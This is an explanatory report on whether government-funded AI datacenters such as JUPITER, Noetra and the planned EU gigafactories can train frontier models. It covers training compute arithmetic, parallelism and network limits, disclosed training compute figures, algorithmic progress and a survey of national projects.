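# Can national AI datacenter projects train frontier models, and can networks of smaller sites replace one large cluster?

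## What training a frontier model involves and what must travel between chips

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in the world at the time of its release. Companies train these models in datacenters full of specialized chips, mostly graphics processors (GPUs) from the American firm Nvidia. The largest company sites hold hundreds of thousands of chips. Governments now fund AI datacenters too, but most of these hold thousands to tens of thousands. JUPITER, a European public supercomputer in Jülich, Germany, has 23,536 chips, according to *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026).

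A government might have 20,000 chips in one place, or 10,000 in each of three cities. Whether it can train a frontier model with them depends on how fast the chips can calculate and how fast they can exchange data. A training run takes a certain number of calculations, and each chip can do only so many per second. Chips that train one model together also exchange data constantly, in some cases hundreds of times a second, and a cable between cities carries far less data per second than the wiring inside a rack.

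### One training step

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English, a token averages about four characters. The model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, arranged in layers. Training adjusts the parameters in small steps until the model predicts the next token well.

*The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the network traffic of training, divides a training step into four phases. In the forward pass, a portion of text goes through the model's layers, and the model predicts the next token at each position. In the backward pass, the software compares those predictions with the real text and works back from the last layer to the first, calculating how a slight change in each parameter would affect the error. The result is the gradient, a set of corrections with one number for every parameter.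 Chips can hold only a little text in memory at a time, so they repeat both passes on many portions and add up the gradients. Then, in the update, the software changes all the parameters at once.

The text used for one update is called a batch. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, used batches of about 3.2 million tokens, which Avesani and colleagues equate to some 26 copies of Dante's *Divine Comedy*. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024, used batches of up to 63 million tokens, as the research organization Epoch AI notes in *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* At that batch size, training on 33 trillion tokens takes about 520,000 updates. Larger batches would mean fewer updates and therefore fewer synchronizations, but beyond the critical batch size, adding more text to each update brings sharply diminishing returns.

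Each step starts from the parameters that the previous step produced, so two cities can't work on steps 1,000 and 1,001 at the same time. The chips have to split the work within each step and finish together, so one slow or broken chip holds up all the others. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, give the example of Meta's Llama 3, whose training on 16,384 chips was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours.

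### How much arithmetic a run takes

Engineers measure training compute in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. By a standard rule, training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D FLOP. For each token, the forward pass uses two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass takes about twice as many, which brings the total to six. The rule leaves out attention, the work of comparing tokens with one another, which adds little for short texts but a large amount for very long ones.

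Many current models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only a small part of their parameters on any given token, so the rule needs an amendment. In an ordinary, or dense, model, every token passes through the same large block of parameters in each layer. A mixture-of-experts model instead has many smaller blocks in each layer, called experts, and a small component called the router picks a few of them for each token. Nvidia's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) therefore counts only the active parameters, the ones a token passes through, so that training takes about 6 × active parameters × tokens.

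*DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, trained on 33 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A dense model of the same size trained on the same text would take 33 times as much compute.

When Nvidia's engineers trained the older DeepSeek-V3 on GB200 chips, which Nvidia sells in racks of 72, they measured about 1.05 × 10¹⁵ useful FLOP per second per chip. At that speed, a single chip would take about 290 years to complete the DeepSeek-V4 training run.

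### How chips share a model

Developers spread training over many chips to save time and to provide enough memory. The memory must hold the parameters, the gradient, the running averages that guide each update and the intermediate results of the forward pass. Avesani and colleagues put the total at 4 to 10 times the size of the model alone. At two bytes per parameter, the 1.6 trillion parameters of DeepSeek-V4's larger version take 3.2 terabytes (TB), so training it needs very roughly 13 to 32 TB. A GB200 rack has 13.4 TB of chip memory, according to Nvidia's specifications, so one working copy of the model fills roughly one to two and a half racks. Mixture-of-experts models must also keep every expert in memory, although each token uses only a few.

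Developers split the work in four main ways and usually combine several of them.

With data parallelism, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. Each group computes a different gradient, so the groups combine their gradients before each update so that every copy changes in the same way. They exchange one number per parameter per update, which for the DeepSeek model is 3.2 TB at two bytes per number. Mixture-of-experts designs increase the amount of data exchanged relative to computation, because the gradient covers all the parameters while the amount of arithmetic depends only on the active ones.

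The usual procedure for combining gradients is the ring all-reduce. The participants cut the gradient into pieces and pass them around a circle, adding as they go, then pass the finished sums around once more. Each of p participants sends 2(p − 1)/p times the size of the gradient, which is always less than twice that size. Avesani and colleagues tested data parallelism by training a GPT-2 model of roughly 128 million parameters on up to seven machines, each with one chip, over links of 10 gigabits per second. The ring formula predicts exchanges of about 200, 310 and 350 milliseconds for two, four and seven machines, and they measured 170, 250 and 340. Seven machines processed 4.7 times as many tokens per second as one, and the exchange took a quarter of each step. The percentages do not apply to a frontier run, because the model is tiny by current standards and the network is slow, but the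 formula looks good enough for planning.

Data parallelism tolerates delay well, partly because the exchange is infrequent and chips can keep computing during it. The backward pass finishes the last layer first, so the software can send that layer's gradient while the chips are still working on earlier layers, as Li, Golden and colleagues (2026) explain in *ScaleAcross Explorer*, an account of Meta's training across several buildings.

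Pipeline parallelism divides the model by layers. One group of chips holds the first layers, the next group holds the following ones, and each passes its intermediate results to the next. In the backward pass, corrections travel the other way. The size of a transfer depends on the amount of text it covers and the width of the layers, not on the total number of parameters. *An Efficient, Reliable and Observable Collective Communication Library in Large-scale GPU Training* (2025) puts a typical transfer in modern models at more than 32 megabytes (MB). To keep every group busy, the software splits the batch into many small portions, and each portion requires a transfer in both directions at every boundary between groups. Some of these transfers can overlap with computing, but the rest leave the receiving group idle, which is why Li and colleagues rate pipeline parallelism as less tolerant of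 distance than data parallelism.

Tensor parallelism splits even the individual matrix multiplications inside a layer across chips. Each chip then has only a partial result, and the chips must combine these results twice per layer in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass. In a worked example by Avesani and colleagues, with eight chips and a GPT-2-sized model, the chips exchange 50 MB every 1.5 milliseconds in the forward pass. The next calculation usually cannot begin until the exchange finishes.

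Expert parallelism, used in mixture-of-experts models, places different experts on different chips. In every mixture-of-experts layer, each token's data must travel to the chips that hold its experts and back, during both the forward and backward passes, so every chip in the group may send data to every other. Nvidia's engineers warn that without careful optimization, this traffic can take up to 60 percent of training time in a model like DeepSeek-V3, whose experts are spread over several servers.

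These differences largely determine where each kind of parallelism runs. Li and colleagues report that in Meta's runs on more than 100,000 chips, tensor and expert parallelism stay inside one zone of a building, pipeline parallelism runs between zones, and data parallelism runs between buildings. When a model has very many experts, its gradient becomes so large that it may be better to swap the last two, with pipeline parallelism running between buildings and data parallelism between zones.

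### Racks, sites and the links between them

A network link's bandwidth is how much data it carries per second, and its latency is how long the first bit takes to arrive. A transfer takes roughly the latency plus the amount of data divided by the bandwidth.

Both get worse as chips sit further apart. Inside a GB200 rack, 72 chips share a network called NVLink, which gives each chip 900 gigabytes per second (GB/s) in each direction. To reach other racks, each chip has one network card that runs at 400 gigabits per second (50 GB/s), according to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72*. Between buildings, companies rarely install enough fiber for all chips to send at full speed at once. Li and colleagues put this shortfall, called oversubscription, between about 3 to 1 and 8 to 1 for buildings in one region, and at 8 to 1 or more for regions over 200 kilometers apart.

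*Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) compares the latency between chips at different distances in Meta's network. The delay is 7 times as long between racks as within one, 15 times as long between zones and 30 times as long between buildings. Li and colleagues put the delay between zones at 20 to 30 microseconds (millionths of a second, µs), which implies about 2 µs within a rack. Over longer distances, the delay comes mainly from the time light takes to travel through glass, which is 5 µs per kilometer.

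| Link | Bandwidth per chip, each way, if all send at once | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Within a GB200 rack | 900 GB/s | about 2 µs |
| Between racks at one site | 50 GB/s | about 15 to 30 µs |
| Between buildings in one region | 6 to 17 GB/s | 50 µs or more |
| Between regions over 200 km apart | 6 GB/s or less | 1,000 µs or more |
| Ordinary 10-gigabit internet line shared by 10,000 chips | 0.0001 GB/s | about 100,000 µs |

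Bandwidth within a rack is already 18 times the bandwidth from the rack to the rest of the site, and hardware designers work around this gap. *LatentMoE* (2026), for instance, models a mixture-of-experts system with its experts on 64 GB200 chips so that their traffic stays within the rack. This is harder on JUPITER, where the fast groups contain only four chips and each chip has 25 GB/s to the outside. The gap narrows to a little under 7 to 1 on Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin. PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait* reports 216 TB/s per rack for NVLink, down from the 260 TB/s Nvidia had announced, and 32.4 TB/s for the ordinary network.

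The bottom rows of the table are the most relevant to a government with three sites, and there the difference between bandwidth and latency matters in practice. Between two sites 500 kilometers apart, the delay is 2.5 milliseconds. Sending the 3.2 TB gradient of the DeepSeek model once takes 43 minutes over a 10-gigabit internet line and 2.6 seconds over dedicated fiber with a thousand times the capacity, so the delay is negligible in either case. A government can speed up this transfer by paying for more fiber. But no amount of spending can shorten the delay, which is a problem for tensor parallelism. Its exchanges come every millisecond or two, so over this distance the chips would spend most of their time waiting even if the link had unlimited bandwidth.

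### Pretraining and reinforcement learning

The steps described so far belong to pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text. Developers then train the model further. DeepSeek-AI, for example, first made specialist versions of its pretrained model for fields such as mathematics and coding. Each specialist learned from selected examples and then went through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a scoring system rates the attempts, and an update makes attempts like the higher-rated ones more likely. DeepSeek-AI then trained a single model to imitate all the specialists.

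Reinforcement learning still involves gradients and updates, but much of the work is generating the model's attempts at tasks. Copies of the model can do this independently. They receive updated parameters from time to time and send back mostly text, which is far smaller than a gradient. Epoch AI expects much of the computing power in a very large future run to go into generating such text, so it treats a run of pure pretraining as the worst case for sites that are far apart.

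## How many chips a frontier training run needs

The length of a training run depends on the total arithmetic, the number of chips, each chip's peak speed and the utilization, which is the share of that peak speed that goes into useful model arithmetic. A day has 86,400 seconds, so:

days = total FLOP / (chips × peak FLOP per second × utilization × 86,400)

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, about ten times the estimate for DeepSeek-V4, would take 25,000 Nvidia H100s about 134 days at 35 percent utilization. The H100, the main training chip of 2023 and 2024, has a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, and large runs often achieve 30 to 40 percent of peak. At 35 percent, 25,000 H100s do about 7.5 × 10²³ useful FLOP a day. The newer GB200 has a peak of about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so each one counts as roughly 2.5 H100-equivalents.

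| Chips (16-bit arithmetic, 35% utilization) | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 H100s | 13 days | 134 days | 669 days |
| 100,000 H100s | 3 days | 33 days | 167 days |
| 10,000 GB200s | 13 days | 132 days | 661 days |
| 30,000 GB200s | 4 days | 44 days | 220 days |

The first row describes a cluster about the size of JUPITER, whose chips are from the same generation as the H100. The same formula can also give the number of chips needed to meet a deadline. Completing 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days requires about 33,000 H100s or 13,000 GB200s. Completing 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the same time requires about 167,000 H100s or 66,000 GB200s.

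These figures change only moderately with utilization. The 134-day run would take 156 days at 30 percent utilization and 117 days at 40 percent. Nvidia's engineers measured a speed for DeepSeek-V3 on GB200s equal to 42 percent of the chip's 16-bit peak. At that speed, 30,000 GB200s would need 37 days for 10²⁶ FLOP instead of 44. But a benchmark leaves out the failures and restarts of a months-long run, so 35 percent is safer for planning.

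The number format matters more. Chips usually handle 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and Nvidia's coming Rubin chips handle them 4.4 times as fast, according to Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the compute of AI models, in a LessWrong comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). If a developer could do all of a run's arithmetic in 8 bits at the same utilization, every number in the table would halve, and 25,000 H100s would finish 10²⁶ FLOP in 67 days. The real gain is smaller because some calculations need the higher precision. An operation counts as one FLOP in either format, so a run's FLOP count alone doesn't determine how much chip time it took.

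The time a training run takes is inversely proportional to the number of chips, so 10,000 GB200s can do in 132 days what 30,000 can do in 44. A government with few chips can run them for longer, unless the run would take so long that better methods make it out of date.

### What Anthropic disclosed

Companies mostly keep the size of their training runs secret, but on December 4, 2026, two co-founders of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, disclosed some information about training run size.

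In a debate about how to slow AI development, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that companies stop at common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) with Anthropic's own loss figures and reasons not to rely on loss alone. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article about the post by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, Kaplan writes that better algorithms have driven most of the growth in capabilities over the past few years, so a run's total FLOP is much less informative about a model than its loss. He adds that a developer might in future stay at the frontier without any single run above 10²⁶ FLOP, even if it put no limit on the pace of its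 own research.

Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, gave the number the same day on X. He wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and that outsiders have generally overestimated the compute involved. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) notes that Kaplan's post repeats the figure. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that McCandlish also said Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though it can't see their data. The 10²⁶ figure may therefore be a poor guide to how much compute other companies' frontier models took or how much a newcomer would need.

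The total appears to include reinforcement learning. backslashN reports that McCandlish clarified on X that it also covers everything after pretraining. That would make the disclosure stronger, since reinforcement learning can take up a large part of a modern run.

Nesov guesses that several Claude models continue the pretraining of an earlier model, and that one of them, Opus 4.8, may have learned partly from the output of the larger Mythos 5 (distillation). A model made that way can take little compute to train and still depend on a predecessor that took much more. This matters for a government because it may have no such predecessor to learn from.

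The word "most" also allows for exceptions. Nesov points out that Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's strongest models, could have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP without contradicting the statement, and guesses that Opus 5.5 also exceeded that amount. The models below it would then be earlier versions of Opus, probably 4.5 to 4.8, and the smaller Claude models.

Nesov's revision gives an idea of how far off outsiders were. Nesov had guessed that the Opus 4 models had about 650 billion active parameters and learned from 120 tokens per parameter. By the rule of 6 × active parameters × tokens, that comes to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Nesov assumed the training used 8-bit arithmetic on about 50,000 H100s. After the disclosure, Nesov lowered the guess to 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, or about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, in 16-bit arithmetic on about 25,000 H100s. The formula gives 98 days for that run.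 These are one person's guesses, and Nesov fitted the new ones to Anthropic's statement, so they can't confirm that statement. They show that a cluster of JUPITER's size could plausibly have pretrained a model at or near the frontier in early 2026.

The disclosure also matters for laws and treaties that use training compute to decide which models need oversight. The EU AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for its stricter duties, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed it by the end of 2028. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10²⁶, according to 机器之心, so most of the year's Claude models would fall below their compute thresholds. McCandlish wants lawmakers to lower the threshold to 10²⁵, as Anthropic has proposed since June, and to consider what models can do as well. backslashN worries about treaty proposals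 such as Plan A, which would make algorithmic advances public on the assumption that inspectors can watch every cluster large enough to exploit them. Another commenter, 2001zhaozhao, concludes that secret projects would be easier than Plan A assumes and that a pause could not last as long. Nesov replies that it depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and methods have since become three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10²⁶. But 13,000 GB200s can do that in 100 days and fit in about 180 racks, which inspectors could miss far more easily than a site with hundreds of thousands of chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log all their computing by type of work, a check that doesn't depend on the size of any one run.

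### Larger runs and larger sites

Some runs have probably been much larger. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This is also an outside estimate and may be too high, but even half that figure would be well over 10²⁶. According to the table, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take 167 days on 100,000 H100s and nearly two years on 10,000 GB200s.

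How much xAI gained from the extra compute is less clear. The AI news publication Transformer reports in *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked its competitors' algorithmic improvements. If they are right, xAI used more compute to reach performance that its competitors reached with better methods, and training a frontier model in 2025 did not require 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

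Companies are building for larger runs. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since xAI opened Colossus 1 in August 2024, according to Epoch AI's research summary, *AI scaling*. Colossus 1 opened with about 100,000 H100s, so four doublings would bring the record to around 1.6 million H100-equivalents by December 2026. Such a site could do almost 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, about 50 times the amount in Anthropic's disclosure. Thirty thousand GB200s, equivalent to 76,000 H100s, would have about 5 percent of that site's capacity.

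The gap also widens with time. The record site's capacity doubles every seven months, which is about 3.3-fold growth a year, while the computing power of all AI chips sold per quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, by Epoch AI's count. At that rate, if a government bought its chips once and used them for two years, its capacity relative to the record site's would fall by a factor of more than ten.

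But a site's capacity is only an upper limit on the training runs inside it, and companies also use their chips to serve customers and run experiments. Spending figures suggest that one final run can be a small part of a company's computing. At an assumed price of $2 per H100-hour, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $160 million. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) estimates that Anthropic spent close to $10 billion on computing and infrastructure from July to September 2026. Such a run would cost less than 2 percent of that quarter's spending.

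An older statement from Anthropic is consistent with this. In March 2025, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) recorded a message in which Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" and used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and that future models would be much bigger. At the same assumed price, $20 million to $40 million would buy 1.2 to 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so later models could use four times as much compute and still stay below 10²⁶.

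The growth may resume soon. In late November, Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks on safety grounds. Nesov guesses that this run will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic. Thirty thousand GB200s would need 661 days, and even perfect use of 8-bit arithmetic would only cut that to eleven months. If the guess is roughly right, chips that were enough for most of Anthropic's 2026 models would not be enough to repeat its largest 2027 run by the same methods.

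### Why "frontier" needs a date

Better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Companies use the savings, along with additional chips, to build more capable models, so the frontier moves up too. Whether 10,000 GB200s can train a frontier model therefore depends on when the training happens.

The mixture-of-experts design is one such improvement, and reinforcement learning has brought others. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) summarizes a comparison from Kaplan's post. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly the same pretraining loss, but they score 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number. Almost all the improvement across these models therefore came after pretraining.

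Models soon reach the top of any single benchmark, so measuring progress over several years requires a scale that doesn't depend on one benchmark. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built such a scale from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assume that each model has a capability C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score is σ(α(C − D)), where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100 percent. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty is predicted to score 50 percent on it, and the slope determines how quickly the score rises with capability. Because many models were scored on several of the same benchmarks, the fit can place two models on one scale even if they have no benchmark in common.

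On this scale, GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The best available model has improved by 0.55 units a year (95 percent confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Ho and colleagues compared capability with training compute and estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so each year a developer needs only about a sixth as much compute to reach the same capability.

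They acknowledge that a single number for capability is a simplification. Their scale overrates Claude models on images and underrates them on coding. The efficiency estimate also relies on training compute figures, many of them estimated by outsiders. If outsiders overestimated compute more for recent models than for older ones, as Anthropic's disclosure suggests for Claude, the true rate is higher than sixfold.

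If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold each year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP in December 2026 would take 1.7 × 10²⁵ a year later and 2.8 × 10²⁴ the year after that. On 10,000 GB200s, the training run would shrink from 132 days to 22 and then to less than 4.

A national project may not get all of this gain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* sorts the improvements into five categories and gives a much lower figure for the core learning algorithm, less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30 percent a year. That figure excludes the adoption of a well-tuned Transformer, the standard architecture of language models. At 30 percent a year, the 132-day run would still take 102 days a year later. The essay attributes most of the fall in the cost of running models to distillation from ever-better large models.

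The two figures measure different things, so both could be right. The sixfold-a-year figure counts everything that makes models better for the same compute, such as better data and better reinforcement learning. Much of that improvement comes from companies' private datasets and training tasks. A government relying only on published research would probably see the compute it needs for a given level of performance fall more slowly than Anthropic does, though there is no good measurement of the difference.

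Small runs may also benefit less than large ones from better training methods. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a mixture-of-experts design cuts the compute needed by a factor of only 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP but by a factor of 4 at 10²⁵. A site that can do 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP is probably large enough to get most of the benefit of today's methods. The problem is more likely to affect the extrapolation above, because the methods of 2028 may work less well in a run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP than in larger ones.

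Meanwhile, frontier models are improving quickly. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began rising about 90 percent faster in April 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. On Anthropic's version of the index, 机器之心 reports scores of 169.9 for Fable 5, released in June 2026, and 179.4 for Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model. An unreleased model that Anthropic was using internally in November scored 186.3. A project that set out in June to match Fable 5, then the best public Claude model, and succeeded by early December would have finished 9.5 points behind Fable 5.2 and 16.4 points behind the internal model.

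A government can only partly make up for a lack of chips by running them for longer, because a longer run has to start earlier, with older methods. Suppose a developer has a fixed number of chips and a fixed release date, and can't change its methods once a run has started. A run of T days then uses methods that are T days old at release. If the efficiency of training methods improves sixfold a year, the value of the run is proportional to T × 6^(−T/365), where the first factor is the extra computing and the second is the penalty for older methods. The value is highest when the run lasts 365 / ln 6, or about 204, days. Extending a run from 134 days to 268 doubles the FLOP but raises the value by only 4 percent.

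The assumption that methods stay fixed is too strict, since a developer can improve the data during a run and apply new reinforcement learning methods afterward. If progress is 30 percent a year, the same formula gives nearly four years, by which time the chips would be obsolete. But if progress is anywhere near the faster rate, about seven months is a reasonable upper limit for planning. In 204 days, 10,000 GB200s running 16-bit arithmetic at 35 percent utilization can do about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If 30,000 work together with no loss of efficiency, they can do 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is close to the estimate for Grok 4.

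## What national AI datacenter projects are building

JUPITER is still the strongest public AI machine in the European Union. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) put its capacity at about 24,000 H100-equivalents, slightly less than 10,000 GB200s. EuroHPC JU is the public body that buys supercomputers for the EU and its partner countries. Governments have announced much larger projects, but most are still under construction or at the bidding stage.

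The think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS) indexes "sovereign AI" projects, which governments back with substantial public money for strategic reasons. Its *The Rise of Sovereign AI* lists 185 projects as of June 2026, and 59 percent involve infrastructure such as datacenters and supercomputers. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the disclosed investment, although the totals mix announced plans with money already spent. Outside the ten biggest spenders, a country's total rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars. A rack of 72 Nvidia Rubin chips costs $5 million to $7 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Japan unveil world's first national AI infrastructure*. At that price, $300 million would buy 3,100 to 4,300 chips, or roughly 12,000 to 17,000 H100-equivalents, before paying for a building or electricity.

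The table lists running machines first, then planned ones, and ends with the largest company site. H100-equivalents are based on peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic. The last column is calculated for one training run that uses every chip for 90 days at 35 percent utilization. For the EU's planned "gigafactories", the table shows minimum sizes, assuming the builders choose Rubin chips.

| Project | Chips | H100-equivalents | Power | Status in December 2026 | Who controls it | FLOP in 90 days |
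|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER, Germany | 23,536 | 24,000 | about 16 MW | running | EuroHPC JU and the Jülich research center | 6.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Isambard-AI, UK | 5,448 | 5,400 | about 5 MW | running | University of Bristol, for the government | 1.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud, UAE | over 4,000 | about 10,000 | not public | running | Abu Dhabi government; Oracle operates it | 2.7 × 10²⁵ |
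| SK Telecom cluster, South Korea | 1,536 | 1,500 | not public | running | SK Telecom | 4 × 10²⁴ |
| Huawei Horinger, China | not public | 81,000 | 170 MW | running | Huawei | 2.2 × 10²⁶ |
| Stargate UAE, first two buildings | about 100,000 | 253,000 | 200 MW | under construction | probably G42 as owner; OpenAI as user | 6.8 × 10²⁶ |
| Noetra, Japan | 27,500 | 111,000 | 140 MW | announced, no opening date | company consortium | 3.0 × 10²⁶ |
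| EU medium gigafactory, first phase | 3,400 | 14,000 | 15–30 MW | open for bids | company-led consortium | 3.7 × 10²⁵ |
| EU medium gigafactory, full size | 10,300 | 42,000 | 120 MW | depends on the next EU budget | company-led consortium | 1.1 × 10²⁶ |
| EU large gigafactory, first phase | 5,500 | 22,000 | 20–50 MW | bidding closed, no winners yet | company-led consortium | 6.0 × 10²⁵ |
| EU large gigafactory, full size | 13,800 | 56,000 | 150 MW | depends on the next EU budget | company-led consortium | 1.5 × 10²⁶ |
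| Colossus 2, US (company site) | over 440,000 | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW | running | SpaceXAI | 4.0 × 10²⁷ |

Among the running national machines, only Huawei's site could do 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, and it belongs to a company.

Most national AI datacenter projects are shared research supercomputers, public-private sites meant for training, or campuses that a government hosts for a foreign company. They differ mainly in who decides how the chips are used.

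### Shared research supercomputers

JUPITER serves scientists from many fields, and researchers, companies and public bodies apply for time on it. The same is true of most of Europe's public supercomputers, so a team that wants to train a large model competes for time with climate scientists and biologists.

The EU is also setting up 19 "AI factories", which combine computing power with support for startups, small companies and researchers. *Built for Purpose?*, a policy brief on the EU's plans (Sieker, 2025), puts their size at up to 25,000 H100-equivalents each. Their combined capacity is far below the 475,000 that 19 sites of that size would have, because even JUPITER, the most powerful of these machines, only just approaches 25,000.

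Some public systems in the CNAS index are small. Helios, in Kraków, has 464 Nvidia chips. A section added to the French supercomputer Adastra in 2024 has 112 AMD chips. Spain's planned AI factory for health research has a budget of $97 million and no published chip count. Britain's Isambard-AI, which opened fully in July 2025, is much larger than these but has less than a quarter of JUPITER's chips.

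Even official counts can mix planned and working machines. EuroHPC JU's July press release, *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), includes the French machine Alice Recoque among 12 supercomputers "already deployed". But according to *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026), which EuroHPC JU published in November, the machine will arrive in 2027.

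### Public-private sites meant for training

Japan has the most ambitious project of this kind. SoftBank, Sony, NEC and Honda founded a consortium called Noetra, and 44 companies and organizations have invested in it. Noetra and the national research institute AIST won a public tender on June 30, 2026, to develop AI models for robots and factories. Nvidia then announced it would work with Noetra on a site with 27,500 Rubin chips.

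The government will provide ¥387 billion (about $2.4 billion) in the first year and up to ¥1 trillion over five years, according to Tom's Hardware. After the first two years, funding depends on annual reviews. The racks alone would cost $1.9 billion to $2.7 billion, so the first year's funding is roughly enough to buy them. Nvidia gave no opening date and talked about training trillion-parameter models "as the AI factory expands", which suggests the chips will arrive in stages.

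If Noetra builds the whole site, it could do 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, three times what Anthropic gave as an upper limit for most of its 2026 models. Noetra and South Korea's project are the only ones here whose main purpose is to train models that the government has asked for.

The EU's gigafactories are further from opening. The April 2025 plan was for five sites of at least 100,000 H100-equivalents each, with a €20 billion fund paying about a third of the capital cost. The July 2026 tender instead provides for up to seven sites, four medium and three large. A medium site must start with at least 25,000 H100-equivalents and grow to 75,000, and a large one must start with 40,000 and grow to 100,000.

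EuroHPC JU estimates that each site will cost €4 billion to €5 billion or more. In the first phase, the EU will contribute €100 million to each medium site and €200 million to each large one, and member states must at least match that. The EU's contributions total €1 billion, which is its only firm commitment so far, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). Expanding the sites to full size depends on the next long-term EU budget, which starts in 2028.

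The AI gigafactory schedule has already slipped. EuroHPC JU originally wanted all bids by November 12, but extended the deadline to December 3 for large sites and February 4, 2027 for medium ones to give governments time to commit their money, according to its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). Winners have up to 18 months after signing a contract to start operating, so the first gigafactories will probably open in the second half of 2028.

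The gigafactories could be larger than the table suggests. A full-size large site needs 150 megawatts (MW) of power for its computing equipment, although bidders can argue for less. Noetra plans about 5 kilowatts per chip, and at that rate 150 MW would power about 29,000 Rubins, twice the number required. Bids also score higher for size, up to about 27,500 Rubins, which is also the size of Noetra. A large gigafactory might therefore have 14,000 to 29,000 Rubins, which could do 1.5 to 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days.

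South Korea pays for models and lets companies supply the chips. In its national model program, a group led by the telecom company SK Telecom trained the model A.X K1 on 1,024 Nvidia H200s and later on 1,536. SK Telecom bought these chips itself. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but calculates at the same speed, so the cluster has about 6 percent of JUPITER's computing power.

State projects are harder to separate from company ones in China. Since 2022, the government's "Eastern Data, Western Computing" program has steered datacenters toward inland regions. Huawei has built a large AI site in one of the program's designated areas, Horinger in Inner Mongolia. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports that China had 14 national supercomputing centers and 633 large datacenters in 2023, but these counts are a poor guide to its capacity for AI training.

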